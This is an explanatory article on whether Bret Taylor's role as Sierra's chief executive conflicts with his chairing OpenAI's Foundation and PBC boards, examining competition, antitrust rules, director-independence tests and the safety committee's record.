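# Bret Taylor, Sierra and the conflict-of-interest question at OpenAI

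## Bret Taylor, Sierra and the OpenAI board

Bret Taylor chairs the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He also runs Sierra, which he co-founded in 2023 and which sells AI customer-service agents built partly on OpenAI's models. His two roles raise the question of whether he can hold both without weakening the board's oversight of OpenAI. Watchdog groups say he has a financial interest in decisions he oversees, while Taylor says the companies do not compete and that he can step aside where they overlap.

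Both sides of the dispute use three terms that are easily confused. A conflict of interest is a private interest that could bias someone's judgment in a duty owed to others, whether or not it has done so. A director can therefore have a conflict without committing misconduct. An independent director is a board member judged free of ties that could impair judgment, and which ties count depends on the rule applied. Recusal means staying out of both the discussion of and the vote on a matter in which one has an interest.

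### How Taylor became chair

Taylor joined OpenAI's board in the crisis that followed its firing of Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, on a Friday in November 2023. By the following Wednesday, OpenAI had agreed in principle to take Altman back, with a new initial board of three (Fortune, 2023). Its members were Taylor, as chair; Larry Summers, the former US Treasury Secretary; and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora and the only one of the three who had sat on the old board.

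Taylor was an obvious choice. He had co-created Google Maps, served as co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and chaired Twitter's board through its contentious sale to Elon Musk in 2022. In messages to OpenAI's staff that month, Altman and Taylor said the new board would recruit more directors, improve the governance structure and oversee an independent review of what had happened. Taylor therefore helped decide from the start who would join him on the board and what rules they would follow. He and Summers also formed the committee for the review and chose the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out.

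By then Sierra was well under way. Taylor had left Salesforce in January 2023 and soon had lunch in Palo Alto with Clay Bavor, a Google executive and old colleague. According to *Ex-Salesforce co-CEO Bret Taylor and longtime Googler Clay Bavor raised $110 million* (Robison, 2024), they decided to start a company before they left the restaurant. Sierra launched publicly in February 2024, less than three months after Taylor became OpenAI's chair.

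Taylor told Robison (2024), in *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he’ll recuse himself*, that he accepted the board role, despite having a start-up to launch, because he cared about OpenAI's mission and had feared over that weekend that it was at risk. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity.

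Taylor did not at first intend to stay on the board. In a post of 30 November 2023, Taylor (2023) wrote that he had already had "a full plate of commitments" and intended to step away once the transitional tasks were complete, though he set no date. Axios' *OpenAI formalizes Sam Altman's return, gives Microsoft non-voting board seat* (2023) also reported that he did not plan to remain for the long term. Three years later he still holds the post, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in November 2026 in *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents*. A short spell as emergency chairman while Sierra had no public product would have raised few questions, but an open-ended chairmanship now that Sierra is one of the more valuable private AI companies needs a better defence than the original emergency.

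### What Sierra sells

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to answer questions and carry out tasks, such as handling a customer's refund. Sierra's agents take calls and messages for large companies. At the launch, Sierra had 30 staff, and its agents were handling hundreds of thousands of conversations a month for clients that included WeightWatchers, SiriusXM and Sonos. Sierra built the agents itself, while other vendors sold tools for building them. Bavor told Robison that most people would rather buy a couch than the lumber and cushions to make one. Sierra has since added software that lets clients build and improve their own agents.

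Sierra's clients have become much larger. In *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026), Taylor and Bavor list JPMorganChase, Wells Fargo, HSBC, Cigna and the custody bank BNY. BNY's chief executive joined OpenAI's boards in July 2026. Sierra says almost half of the fifty largest American companies by revenue are its customers.

In early 2024 a typical Sierra agent used four or five models each time a customer wrote in. One might draft the reply, for example, while another guarded against invented facts. Some of the models were open-source and some came from OpenAI and Microsoft, and Sierra's researchers adapted them to each client's needs. The number has since grown to more than fifteen, according to Sierra's *Constellation of models*, which describes how the models fit together.

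When a caller wants to return a pair of shoes, Sierra's platform splits the conversation into separate jobs and gives each to the model that has done best on Sierra's tests for that job. Looking up the order requires a fast model, because the caller is waiting. Checking for fraud requires one that classifies the same behaviour the same way every time. If the return depends on a long and complicated policy, the platform uses a model that can handle a lot of text without losing or inventing details, and it may use another that is better at tone to word the reply. Components that Sierra calls supervisors check the agent's work against the client's rules. The platform also monitors each supplier for delays and errors, and when it finds a problem it sends the work to an equivalent model elsewhere.

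This design affects how much Sierra depends on OpenAI. Taylor told Robison that Sierra was a customer of OpenAI "in addition to a number of others", and a company that can switch suppliers automatically is less vulnerable to any one of them than a company tied to a single model. But if OpenAI had the best model for some difficult job, Sierra could switch only by accepting a worse agent. Sierra's description of the system doesn't list the suppliers or their shares of the work, so it is unclear how much Sierra relies on OpenAI.

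Most business software costs a fixed sum per user. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* describes charging for results instead. Sierra and the client agree beforehand on what counts as an outcome, such as a resolved complaint, a sale, or a subscriber who decides not to cancel, and the client pays for each one. There is usually no charge when the agent fails or has to pass the customer to a human. Sierra may charge by the conversation when an agent's work produces no outcome worth pricing, such as only greeting callers and directing them to the right department.

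Sierra's *Outcomemaxxing* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's pricing, which is based on usage, with Sierra's own, which is based on results. Sierra therefore buys much of what goes into its product by quantity and sells the product by result. To use invented figures, if a resolved complaint earns Sierra $2 and takes 20 cents' worth of model use, Sierra would keep another 10 cents per resolution if its suppliers halved their prices. Better models would resolve more conversations, so fewer would cost Sierra 20 cents and earn nothing. Sierra expects the price of "raw intelligence" to fall while an outcome keeps its value to the client. Competition may force Sierra to pass on some of the savings, but it still has a commercial interest in the prices and model quality of its suppliers, including OpenAI.

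Investors' valuation of Sierra has risen about thirtyfold in under three years. The figures below for the early part of that rise come from Bloomberg Law's *Bret Taylor’s AI Firm to Get Funds at Near-$1 Billion Value* (2024) and Reuters' *OpenAI chair's AI startup Sierra gets $4.5 billion valuation* (2024). The later figures come from the research firm Sacra, Quartz (2026) and Sierra itself.

| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Source |
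|---|---|---|---|
| By launch, February 2024 | $110 million in total | Almost $1 billion, as reported in January | Robison; Bloomberg Law |
| October 2024 | $175 million | $4.5 billion | Reuters |
| September 2025 | $350 million | $10 billion | Sacra |
| May 2026 | $950 million | $15.8 billion | Quartz |
| November 2026 | $1.75 billion (round still open) | $30 billion | Sierra |

The $30 billion in the last row is the price in a round that was still under way on 23 November 2026, led by the investment firms Greenoaks and Lightspeed. Taylor and Bavor wrote "We're raising" that day, Stanciuc also described the round in the present tense, and neither account reported that it had closed.

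Revenue has climbed at a similar pace. Sierra's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its continuing business, reached $150 million in January 2026 and $200 million in May, by Sacra's figures, and passed $400 million in October. The company's valuation was about 79 times revenue in May and about 75 times in November. At such multiples, investors are paying mostly for future growth, so the value of a founder's shares depends heavily on how the market for customer-service AI develops. The November announcement does not give the size of Taylor's holding.

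### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary, with a cap on investors' profits, to pay for research on a larger scale. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary, so the nonprofit board that Taylor began chairing in 2023 oversaw the whole organisation.

The arrangement changed on 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. As chair, Taylor (2025) announced the result in *Built to benefit everyone*. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC (hereafter "the PBC"), a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Both have the same mission, and the profit cap is gone. OpenAI also made commitments to the two attorneys general (hereafter "the restructuring agreements") in a memorandum of understanding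 in California and a statement of no objection in Delaware.

The Foundation controls the PBC through special voting rights, which let it appoint every director and replace any of them at any time. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign that has followed the restructuring closely, only the Foundation can appoint directors, but others can also remove them. The Foundation held only 26% of the PBC when the restructuring closed, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. That stake was worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held 47%.

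The two boards have different duties. Directors of the Foundation answer to the nonprofit, its mission and the public. Directors of the PBC must also advance the mission, but in ordinary business they may weigh stockholders' financial interests too. On safety and security, the restructuring agreements require them to consider only the mission. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this the most important concession the attorneys general won. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can require the PBC to take protective measures, including halting a model's release.

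A director's duty can therefore change with the subject under discussion. Taylor may consider returns to stockholders when the PBC's board discusses what to charge business customers, but not when it discusses whether a new model is safe to release. The Foundation also benefits from the PBC's commercial success, since its wealth is mostly its stake in the PBC. Taylor presented this as an advantage in his announcement, saying that the better the company does, the more the nonprofit will have to spend on its philanthropy.

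The Foundation's board formally supervises the PBC's, but the two have largely the same members. At the restructuring, every Foundation director also took a seat on the PBC's board except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee and attends the PBC's meetings as a non-voting observer. OpenAI said the overlap was meant to avoid "fragmented governance". The restructuring agreements require that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY to both boards, and *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) identified Taylor as the chair of each. In September the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним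 інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) reported the appointment without mentioning a seat on the PBC's board.

The overlap matters most for the chair. If the PBC's board made a decision that favoured a director's outside business, the Foundation's board would be the body with standing to object and, as a last resort, to replace the director. If that business were Sierra, the director would be Taylor, who chairs both boards.

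## What the conflict is said to be

*The OpenAI Files* (2025) is the fullest public case against OpenAI's board. Two American watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published it on 18 June 2025, while OpenAI was still negotiating its restructuring. It draws on more than 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees, according to the Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Much of the material had already appeared in the press, and the groups call their work a collection of "publicly documented concerns".

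The Tech Oversight Project wrote that board members with "significant potential conflicts of interest" were overseeing the restructuring. The report's summary, which a user of the discussion site chachara.club copied out, is slightly stronger. In it, the groups describe "multiple seemingly unaddressed conflicts of interest" and directors' outside investments in companies that benefit from OpenAI partnerships. The summary names Altman but not Taylor or Sierra, though Taylor plainly fits the description.

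The word "potential" barely weakens this charge, because a conflict of interest can exist without having biased anyone. But it does reflect a limit on what the groups alleged. They accused Altman outright of self-dealing but said only that outside interests might sway the other directors.

The groups also state that they received no funding, editorial direction or other support from Elon Musk, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft or any other OpenAI competitor. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, so readers had reason to wonder whether he supported them. The statement doesn't name the groups' funders, and both groups opposed the restructuring, so they chose their evidence as advocates. But Taylor himself has said that Sierra buys from OpenAI, so the central fact about him doesn't depend on their account.

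### Reseller or customer

In July 2025 the Midas Project complained to the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, that OpenAI might have broken the rules for nonprofits. The complaint covered Altman's dual roles, among other things. According to The Shib Daily's *OpenAI Faces IRS Heat*, the group also alleged that Taylor operates a $4.5 billion start-up that "reportedly resells" OpenAI's models. Taylor describes Sierra as one of OpenAI's "customers".

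Sierra is more accurately called a customer of OpenAI than a reseller. A reseller passes on a product largely unchanged, but a bank that hires Sierra gets a finished agent built from several companies' models and Sierra's own software, rather than an OpenAI model to use as it likes. According to Quartz, Taylor described the mixture in May 2026 as base models from OpenAI and Anthropic with further layers that Sierra developed itself.

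Calling Sierra a customer of OpenAI also slightly understates the relationship, because the same term would describe a law firm that pays for ChatGPT. Sierra uses OpenAI's models as part of the product it sells. That doesn't make it a reseller, but Taylor, who co-founded Sierra and chairs OpenAI's board, would still have a personal interest in what OpenAI charges for its models.

### The ties between the two companies

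Sierra's purchase of OpenAI's models is the best documented tie between the companies, though neither has published how much Sierra spends. The relationship grew closer in February 2026, when OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform on which large companies build, deploy and manage AI agents, and named six young companies, including Sierra, as "Frontier Partners" (OpenAI, 2026). The partners were to work closely with OpenAI to learn what customers need, design solutions and support deployment. OpenAI did not mention in the announcement that Sierra's chief executive chairs its board. It also gave no terms for the partnership, so any suggestion that Sierra gets cheaper models or earlier access is a guess.

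Frontier also made OpenAI a seller in Sierra's market. TBPN Digest (2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of engineers to work inside client companies, for example to help T-Mobile build AI for customer service. Sierra also builds customer service AI for its clients. No reported case shows that Sierra has lost business to OpenAI.

Sierra also has documented links to OpenAI's competitors. It buys models from Anthropic. GV, the venture arm of Google's parent company, Alphabet, led Sierra's May 2026 funding round together with the investment firm Tiger Global, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI agent startup Sierra valued at $15B in new $950M funding round* (2026). Sierra presumably gains when several companies make good models and compete on price, whereas OpenAI's stockholders would gain more if OpenAI pulled ahead.

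The evidence is weakest on what Taylor might learn as chair. A chair can expect to hear about new products, prices and possible acquisitions before the public does, and all of these would interest the head of an agent company. OpenAI's staff may also learn about the plans and clients of Sierra's rival Decagon, which sells customer-service agents too and is another of the six Frontier Partners. Contrary Research, which profiles start-ups for investors, says the chairmanship gives Taylor "firsthand insight" into the evolution of language models. This is an outsider's opinion of the post's value to Sierra, not evidence that Taylor has passed confidential information from one company to the other. Nobody has reported that he has.

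Sierra and OpenAI share investors. Sierra lists Benchmark, Sequoia, Greenoaks, GV and Tiger Global as earlier lead investors who are investing again in its latest round. Sequoia and Tiger Global had also bought OpenAI shares by 2023. The current overlap is hard to measure because OpenAI's published breakdown does not list these investors separately. A fund with money in both companies would want them to get along, but its holdings do not make Taylor any richer, so this tie adds little to the case against him.

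### The argument and the size of the stake

Set out in premises, the case against Taylor is short:

1. Taylor has a large financial stake in Sierra.
2. OpenAI's decisions affect what Sierra is worth.
3. The chair of OpenAI's board can influence those decisions.
4. The chair owes his judgment to OpenAI and its mission, and not to Sierra.
5. So Taylor has a private interest that could bias a judgment he owes to others.

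The conclusion is only that a conflict exists, and it follows if the premises are true. Premise 4 is hard to dispute. The stockholders whose returns the PBC's directors may weigh are OpenAI's.

Premise 1 is certainly true of Taylor as a founder and chief executive, though the exact size of his stake is uncertain. YesPress' *Bret Taylor*, an online profile and not a strong source, puts it at about 25%. Quartz reports that Taylor and Bavor first became billionaires in September 2025, when investors valued Sierra at $10 billion. But a quarter of Sierra would already have been worth more than $1.1 billion at its October 2024 valuation of $4.5 billion. Either the people who compile billionaire rankings discounted or overlooked his shares in 2024, or he owns less than a quarter. A more cautious assumption is that he owns a tenth, which would have been worth $1 billion in September 2025.

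The table uses Sierra's latest valuation of $30 billion. For comparison, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 shows that Taylor received $140,000 that year as a director.

| Assumed stake | Value of stake | Effect of a 1% change in Sierra's value | Multiple of Taylor's 2024 board pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $7.5 billion | $75 million | About 536 |
| 10% | $3 billion | $30 million | About 214 |

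These are paper values. The $1.75 billion of new shares would dilute existing holders. If the $30 billion includes the new money, a 25% stake would shrink to about 23.5%, or $7.1 billion. Even on the cautious assumption, an OpenAI decision that moved Sierra's value by 1% would affect Taylor's finances far more than his pay for overseeing OpenAI.

### Taylor's replies

Only premises 2 and 3 are disputed. Taylor answered both in February 2024, when Sierra launched and Robison asked him about his two roles. He said Sierra worked at "a slightly higher altitude" than OpenAI and made a product for enterprises. His point was that OpenAI supplied the underlying models and Sierra built finished agents on top of them, so the two sold different things, which was a fair description in early 2024.

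OpenAI has since moved up the software stack. It released AgentKit, a set of tools for building agents, in October 2025 and Frontier four months later. Fortune (2026) called Frontier OpenAI's "most aggressive move into the corporate world yet". The platform connects agents to a client's customer records and support-ticket systems, keeps a memory of past work, and controls what each agent may do. OpenAI's engineers work with the client's staff to get the agents running. CX Today's *OpenAI Frontier Promises AI Coworkers. Can Your Enterprise Deliver?* said the platform would be particularly relevant to contact centres and customer service. Sierra has moved down the stack a little with its own agent-building tools.

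Taylor's altitude reply is still partly right. Frontier can run agents from other vendors, so a client might buy its customer service agent from Sierra and manage it on OpenAI's platform, and both companies would gain. Much of Frontier's work is also unrelated to customer service. OpenAI's announcement describes agents that trace the causes of failed hardware tests in a few minutes, a job that took engineers about four hours. But a telephone company that wants an AI agent to answer its callers can now build one with OpenAI's help or buy one from Sierra, so Taylor's reply no longer works as a general denial that the two companies compete.

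Taylor also pointed out, correctly, that Sierra is not building artificial general intelligence (AGI). This matters because a director who ran Anthropic would be competing with OpenAI to build AGI and would have a stake in nearly every research decision, whereas Taylor's interest is limited to how OpenAI's models and products affect one line of business software. But his point doesn't show that premise 2 is false, because OpenAI and Sierra can compete for a bank's customer-service budget without either of them building AGI.

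His remaining reply, that his job at OpenAI is "governance" and not day-to-day operations, disputes premise 3. A chair would not normally set the price of a model or decide which client gets a team of engineers, so the reply would nearly settle the matter if the critics were worried about small favours of that kind. But a board hires and can dismiss the chief executive who runs those operations, and it normally considers large acquisitions, fundraising and changes of strategy. The restructuring was governance on any definition. It lifted the cap on investors' profits, which made OpenAI more attractive to investors, whose money pays for both the models that Sierra buys and the agents that Sierra may have to compete with.

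Sierra's ability to switch suppliers is a better answer for Taylor than some of those he gave. It weakens premise 2 where Sierra is a buyer, because Sierra could move work to Anthropic's models if OpenAI raised its prices. It doesn't help where Sierra is a rival, because a cheap customer-service agent from OpenAI would threaten Sierra's sales whichever models Sierra used. The rivalry is therefore the more serious tie, although the discussion in 2024 was mostly about Sierra as a customer.

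Taylor's interest in Sierra could also favor either side of a decision at OpenAI. Suppose the board were considering whether to release a model that handled long and complicated conversations much better than existing ones. As a buyer, Sierra would want the model soon. But if the model also let a bank build its own service agent in a week, Sierra would benefit from OpenAI holding it back. These opposite interests would cancel out only if they happened to be equally strong on that decision. They also make bias harder to spot, because either vote could suit some part of Sierra's business.

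### Whether any decision favoured Sierra

No public evidence shows that OpenAI made a decision in order to help Sierra, or that Taylor pressed for one. The closest thing to such a decision is the choice of Sierra as a Frontier Partner, which gave it a closer working relationship with OpenAI and some publicity. Nobody has reported who chose the partners or whether Taylor was involved. Decagon, a direct rival of Sierra, received the same status, which counts against favouritism because a chair trying to help Sierra would probably not have wanted its rival included.

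OpenAI's tax return doesn't settle the matter. OpenAI answered "No" to the question of whether it had done business with a director or with a company in which such insiders have a controlling share of 35% or more. A 25% holding would fall below that threshold unless it carried extra votes. The return also covers only the nonprofit, while the for-profit companies beneath it sold the models.

The allegations about Altman show what stronger evidence would look like, because they concern a particular transaction with a price and an obvious gain for the person proposing it. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman about possible conflicts of interest at OpenAI. Its letter cites press reports that he had proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company into which he had put $375 million of his own money. The deal would have raised Helion's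 value more than sixfold. The letter does not mention Taylor or Sierra, and nobody has identified a comparable transaction involving Taylor.

### The ban on serving two competitors

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law of 1914, forbids anyone to serve at the same time as a director or officer of two competing corporations if each has capital, surplus and undivided profits above a certain threshold. The threshold in the statute is $10 million, which yearly adjustments have raised to more than $50 million. The statute does not limit the ban to publicly traded companies, though Fortune wrote in 2023 that it covers only those. It exempts banks and otherwise refers simply to corporations.

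Before October 2025, OpenAI's business was a limited liability company, and a lawyer could have argued that section 8 did not apply to it because the section covers corporations. The business is now a PBC, which is a corporation. Sierra is one too, and SiliconANGLE gives its full name as Sierra Technologies Inc. Taylor is a director of the PBC and chief executive of Sierra, so the remaining question is whether the two companies compete, and how much.

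The statute makes exceptions where the overlap is small. One applies if less than 2% of either corporation's total sales come from products that compete with the other's. Customer-service agents are Sierra's main business, so it would probably exceed 2% if Frontier counts as a competing product, but OpenAI might not. If OpenAI's yearly sales were $20 billion, for example, 2% would be $400 million, which is about as much as Sierra's entire recurring revenue. OpenAI could take a good deal of business from Sierra and still fall within the exception. Its announcement of Frontier gives no revenue figures, so the public cannot tell whether its competing sales are below 2%.

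If the ban applied, Taylor could not comply by staying out of particular votes, because it forbids holding both posts at all. But the statute generally allows a person who was eligible when chosen to stay for a year after a change in either company's business makes the posts incompatible.

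## Whether Taylor and the board he chairs are independent

A director can be independent of one thing and not of another. In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), a dispute over the directors of Martha Stewart's company, the Supreme Court of Delaware said that judges must ask "independent from whom and independent for what purpose?" That question is relevant to Taylor because OpenAI's Foundation and its PBC are both Delaware corporations. He is independent of OpenAI's management, but whether he is independent of its business depends on which rule applies and who applies it. The independence of the boards themselves is also in question, since the Foundation's board oversees the PBC's and has nearly the same members.

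### Independence from management

Taylor has no job at OpenAI beyond his seats on its boards, and the critics accept that he is not part of management. In a September 2026 review of the restructuring agreements, Not For Private Gain conceded that Altman was the only director who was an employee or manager. It wrote that, on a "restrictive definition of independence", the PBC had the independent majority that the agreements require.

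This matters somewhat, because the board has to supervise Altman. Sierra even makes Taylor slightly more independent, since his stake in it is worth so much that he doesn't need to please Altman to keep a director's fee. But Altman's staff sell models to Sierra and run the partner programme it belongs to, so Taylor still has a business reason to stay on good terms with the people he supervises.

### Independence from the business

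Before the restructuring, OpenAI described its independent directors as people who held no equity in OpenAI. This is a poor test of independence, since Altman held no shares directly either, though it is easy to apply and removes an obvious temptation. *The OpenAI Files* objected that a director without shares could still profit from OpenAI through outside companies, as Taylor could through Sierra.

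The restructuring agreements contain a broader test. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, meaning they cannot be employees or managers and must have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". Delaware's statement of no objection has a matching term.

This is strict if read literally. The word "could" makes it almost the same as the definition of a conflict of interest, so if Taylor has a conflict, he is not independent. But the memorandum leaves it to the PBC's board, which Taylor chairs, to decide whether he is independent. If critics argued that the board had misjudged him, OpenAI could reply that the judgment was the board's to make. Under the memorandum, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where the attorney general would probably find it hard to overturn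 a decision the board had made in good faith.

OpenAI lists Taylor and every other Foundation director except Altman as independent, but gives no reasons. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) had already warned that the PBC's board might read the clause too narrowly, and urged the attorneys general to scrutinise the board's decisions.

Stock exchanges use both numerical limits and judgment to decide whether a director is independent, and their rules would apply to OpenAI if it listed its shares. Under section 303A.02 of the New York Stock Exchange's manual, a director is not independent if he works for a company whose payments to or from the listed company exceed $1 million or 2% of his employer's revenue, whichever is greater. Nasdaq's rule 5605(a)(2) sets the limit at $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater.

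The difference matters for Taylor. Suppose that Sierra has yearly revenue of $150 million and pays OpenAI $6 million for models, and that OpenAI's revenue is $10 billion. The example is hypothetical because neither company has published the real payments.

| | New York Stock Exchange | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue that sets the limit | Sierra's, $150 million | OpenAI's, $10 billion |
| Percentage | 2% | 5% |
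| Limit | $3 million | $500 million |
| Sierra's payments | $6 million | $6 million |
| Result for Taylor | Fails | Passes |

Taylor would pass Nasdaq's test even if Sierra spent all its revenue on OpenAI's models, because a small company's payments to a very large one will almost never reach 5% of the seller's revenue. The New York test suits this case better because the concern about Taylor is how much OpenAI matters to Sierra, rather than the reverse.

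For a company of Sierra's size, the New York limit is 2% of revenue. If Sierra spent a tenth of its revenue on models (another invented figure), Taylor would fail the test once OpenAI received more than a fifth of that spending. Sierra buys from several suppliers, so he might pass or fail. Sierra could settle this part of the argument by publishing the percentage of its revenue that it pays to OpenAI.

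Passing would not show that Taylor is independent of OpenAI's business, though, because both numerical tests measure only payments, not competition. A director could run OpenAI's fiercest competitor, never pay OpenAI anything, and pass both. For other ties, the exchanges also require the board to be satisfied that the director has no material relationship with the company (New York) or none that would interfere with independent judgment (Nasdaq). A listing would therefore leave the decision about competition where it is now, with Taylor's fellow directors.

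OpenAI's old definition of independence, which ruled out directors who held equity in the company, was far from ordinary practice. The New York Stock Exchange's guidance is mainly concerned with independence from management, so it does not treat even a large shareholding as a bar in itself.

OpenAI may not need a majority of independent directors under the exchanges' rules. Both exchanges waive that requirement when one holder has more than half the votes for directors, and the Foundation alone appoints the PBC's board. The PBC's obligations to the attorneys general would still require an independent majority, under the test that its own board applies.

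### Six directors of ten

Other directors besides Taylor have outside business interests. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain counted six of the Foundation's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

| Director | Tie |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including Helion and the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences |
| Bret Taylor | Chief executive of Sierra |
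| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, whose chatbot platform Poe is a major OpenAI customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Head of Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Head of BNY, an OpenAI customer |

The other four were Kolter, the physician Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the restructuring after one year, identifies another tie for D'Angelo, who holds equity in the chipmaker Cerebras. Cerebras signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum.

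These ties are not equally strong. BNY takes in more than $15 billion a year, so it could pay OpenAI $300 million before Vince failed the New York test, and a bad year at OpenAI would do the bank little harm. Sierra's whole business is a kind of product that OpenAI now helps clients build. The count is good evidence that commercial ties are common on the board, but it wrongly gives Vince's tie the same weight as Taylor's.

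Vélez and Vince joined in July 2026. Taylor said their experience would matter "as OpenAI serves more businesses and people around the world", and Dina read the appointments as preparation for a stock market listing. They were sensible choices for a company that sells to banks, but they did not make the board more independent of OpenAI's business. Vince's appointment also created an awkward connection with Taylor, because Vince runs BNY, which is also a client of Sierra. If the PBC's board considers whether either of them is independent, the other is entitled to vote despite that business relationship.

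All six directors with ties also sat on the PBC's nine-member board. If every listed tie were disqualifying, only three of the nine would be independent, short of the five needed for a majority. The problem would have existed before the July appointments too, since the same three would have been a minority of the seven directors then on the board. If only Altman's position were disqualifying, eight would be independent. Not For Private Gain therefore rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on this point and did not say that it had broken the agreements.

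OpenAI can keep a majority of independent directors on the PBC's board without counting Taylor. Even if the board found that he, Altman and two others were not independent, five of its nine directors still would be. The memorandum also doesn't require the chair to be independent.

Such a finding would, however, restrict Taylor's role on the board. The memorandum requires the PBC to have separate committees for audit and risk, for pay, and for nominations and governance, and only independent directors may sit on them. Taylor would have to stay off all three and would lose any formal role in the nominations committee, which is an important one for a chair. The coalition found no public confirmation that the committees exist or of who sits on them, so outsiders cannot tell whether his classification has made any difference so far.

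### Two boards with nearly the same members

A Foundation director with no commercial ties could still supervise the PBC poorly if he also sat on its board, because he would be reviewing his own decisions. In early September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors, all but Kolter, also sat on the PBC's board.

The attorneys general secured more than OpenAI had first offered. Its original plan would have removed the nonprofit from overseeing the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). But Not For Private Gain argued that the Foundation's power to appoint and remove the PBC's directors would be "effectively meaningless" if the people on both boards were loyal mainly to the PBC, because they would have to dismiss themselves.

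There is a reasonable case for some overlap, because directors who attend the PBC's meetings know what it is doing, whereas a wholly separate board might have to rely on whatever the company chose to pass on. But the memorandum already provides another way to keep a director informed. Kolter observes the PBC's meetings without a vote and receives the information that its directors regularly receive. OpenAI could give other Foundation directors the same access without giving them votes at the PBC.

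The memorandum's main remedy for divided loyalty is annual training in the duties that directors owe to each board. The PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so an officer of the company helps teach the Foundation's directors when they must put the mission ahead of the company's interests. Even if the training is good, it is a weak substitute for having separate directors.

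Besides its shares in the PBC, the Foundation holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the PBC's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this reward for fast growth could make the safety committee more willing to approve a model. Moving people off the PBC's board would not remove that incentive, because the Foundation itself holds the warrant.

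OpenAI was required to have a second director serving only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026. On 9 September, the OpenAI Foundation announced the appointment of Paul Christiano, who attends the PBC's board only as a non-voting observer. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend.

His appointment fits the purpose of the requirement better than its wording. The memorandum calls for a "current" director to serve only on the Foundation's board, and OpenAI had said that one would "transition" to that role. This suggests that someone would give up a seat on the PBC's board, but OpenAI added a newcomer instead. The number of directors on both boards stayed at nine, now out of eleven. The *OpenAI Report Card* still accepts that the appointment met the requirement, but calls it the bare minimum.

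Christiano is hard to dismiss as a friendly choice. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. But he and Kolter have only two of eleven votes, far too few to replace a PBC director by themselves. They are more likely to have influence through the safety committee, on which both sit.

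### The safety committee's record

The committee has become more separate from management since it began. OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024 with Taylor as chair and Altman as a member, so the chief executive was helping to review the safety of his own company's work. That September, OpenAI reorganised the committee under Kolter, and Taylor and Altman left. The memorandum now bars a PBC director from chairing the committee, though its other members may sit on both boards.

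The best public evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's case against OpenAI. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of models. On many other occasions, its questions and requests for data had held up a model before the final review. Kolter also said the committee had met no pushback.

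Delays can cost OpenAI sales, so this is real evidence that the committee is independent and does not exist only on paper. The coalition notes that the public does not know when or why the committee used its powers, and the evidence would be stronger with those details. Kolter's account would fit both a two-day delay to finish paperwork and a two-month delay over a dangerous capability. The absence of pushback could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse.

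Taylor's testimony at the same trial was less reassuring. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it did not. He said that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". This was a fair answer about research, and the coalition agrees that the nonprofit is not meant to do safety research itself. But Taylor chairs the nonprofit's board, and one of its committees can stop the PBC from releasing a model. It is odd that he described safety as the company's job without mentioning that power. One answer in court does not prove how he runs the board, but it supports the coalition's concern that OpenAI's leaders think of the Foundation mainly as a charity that gives away money.

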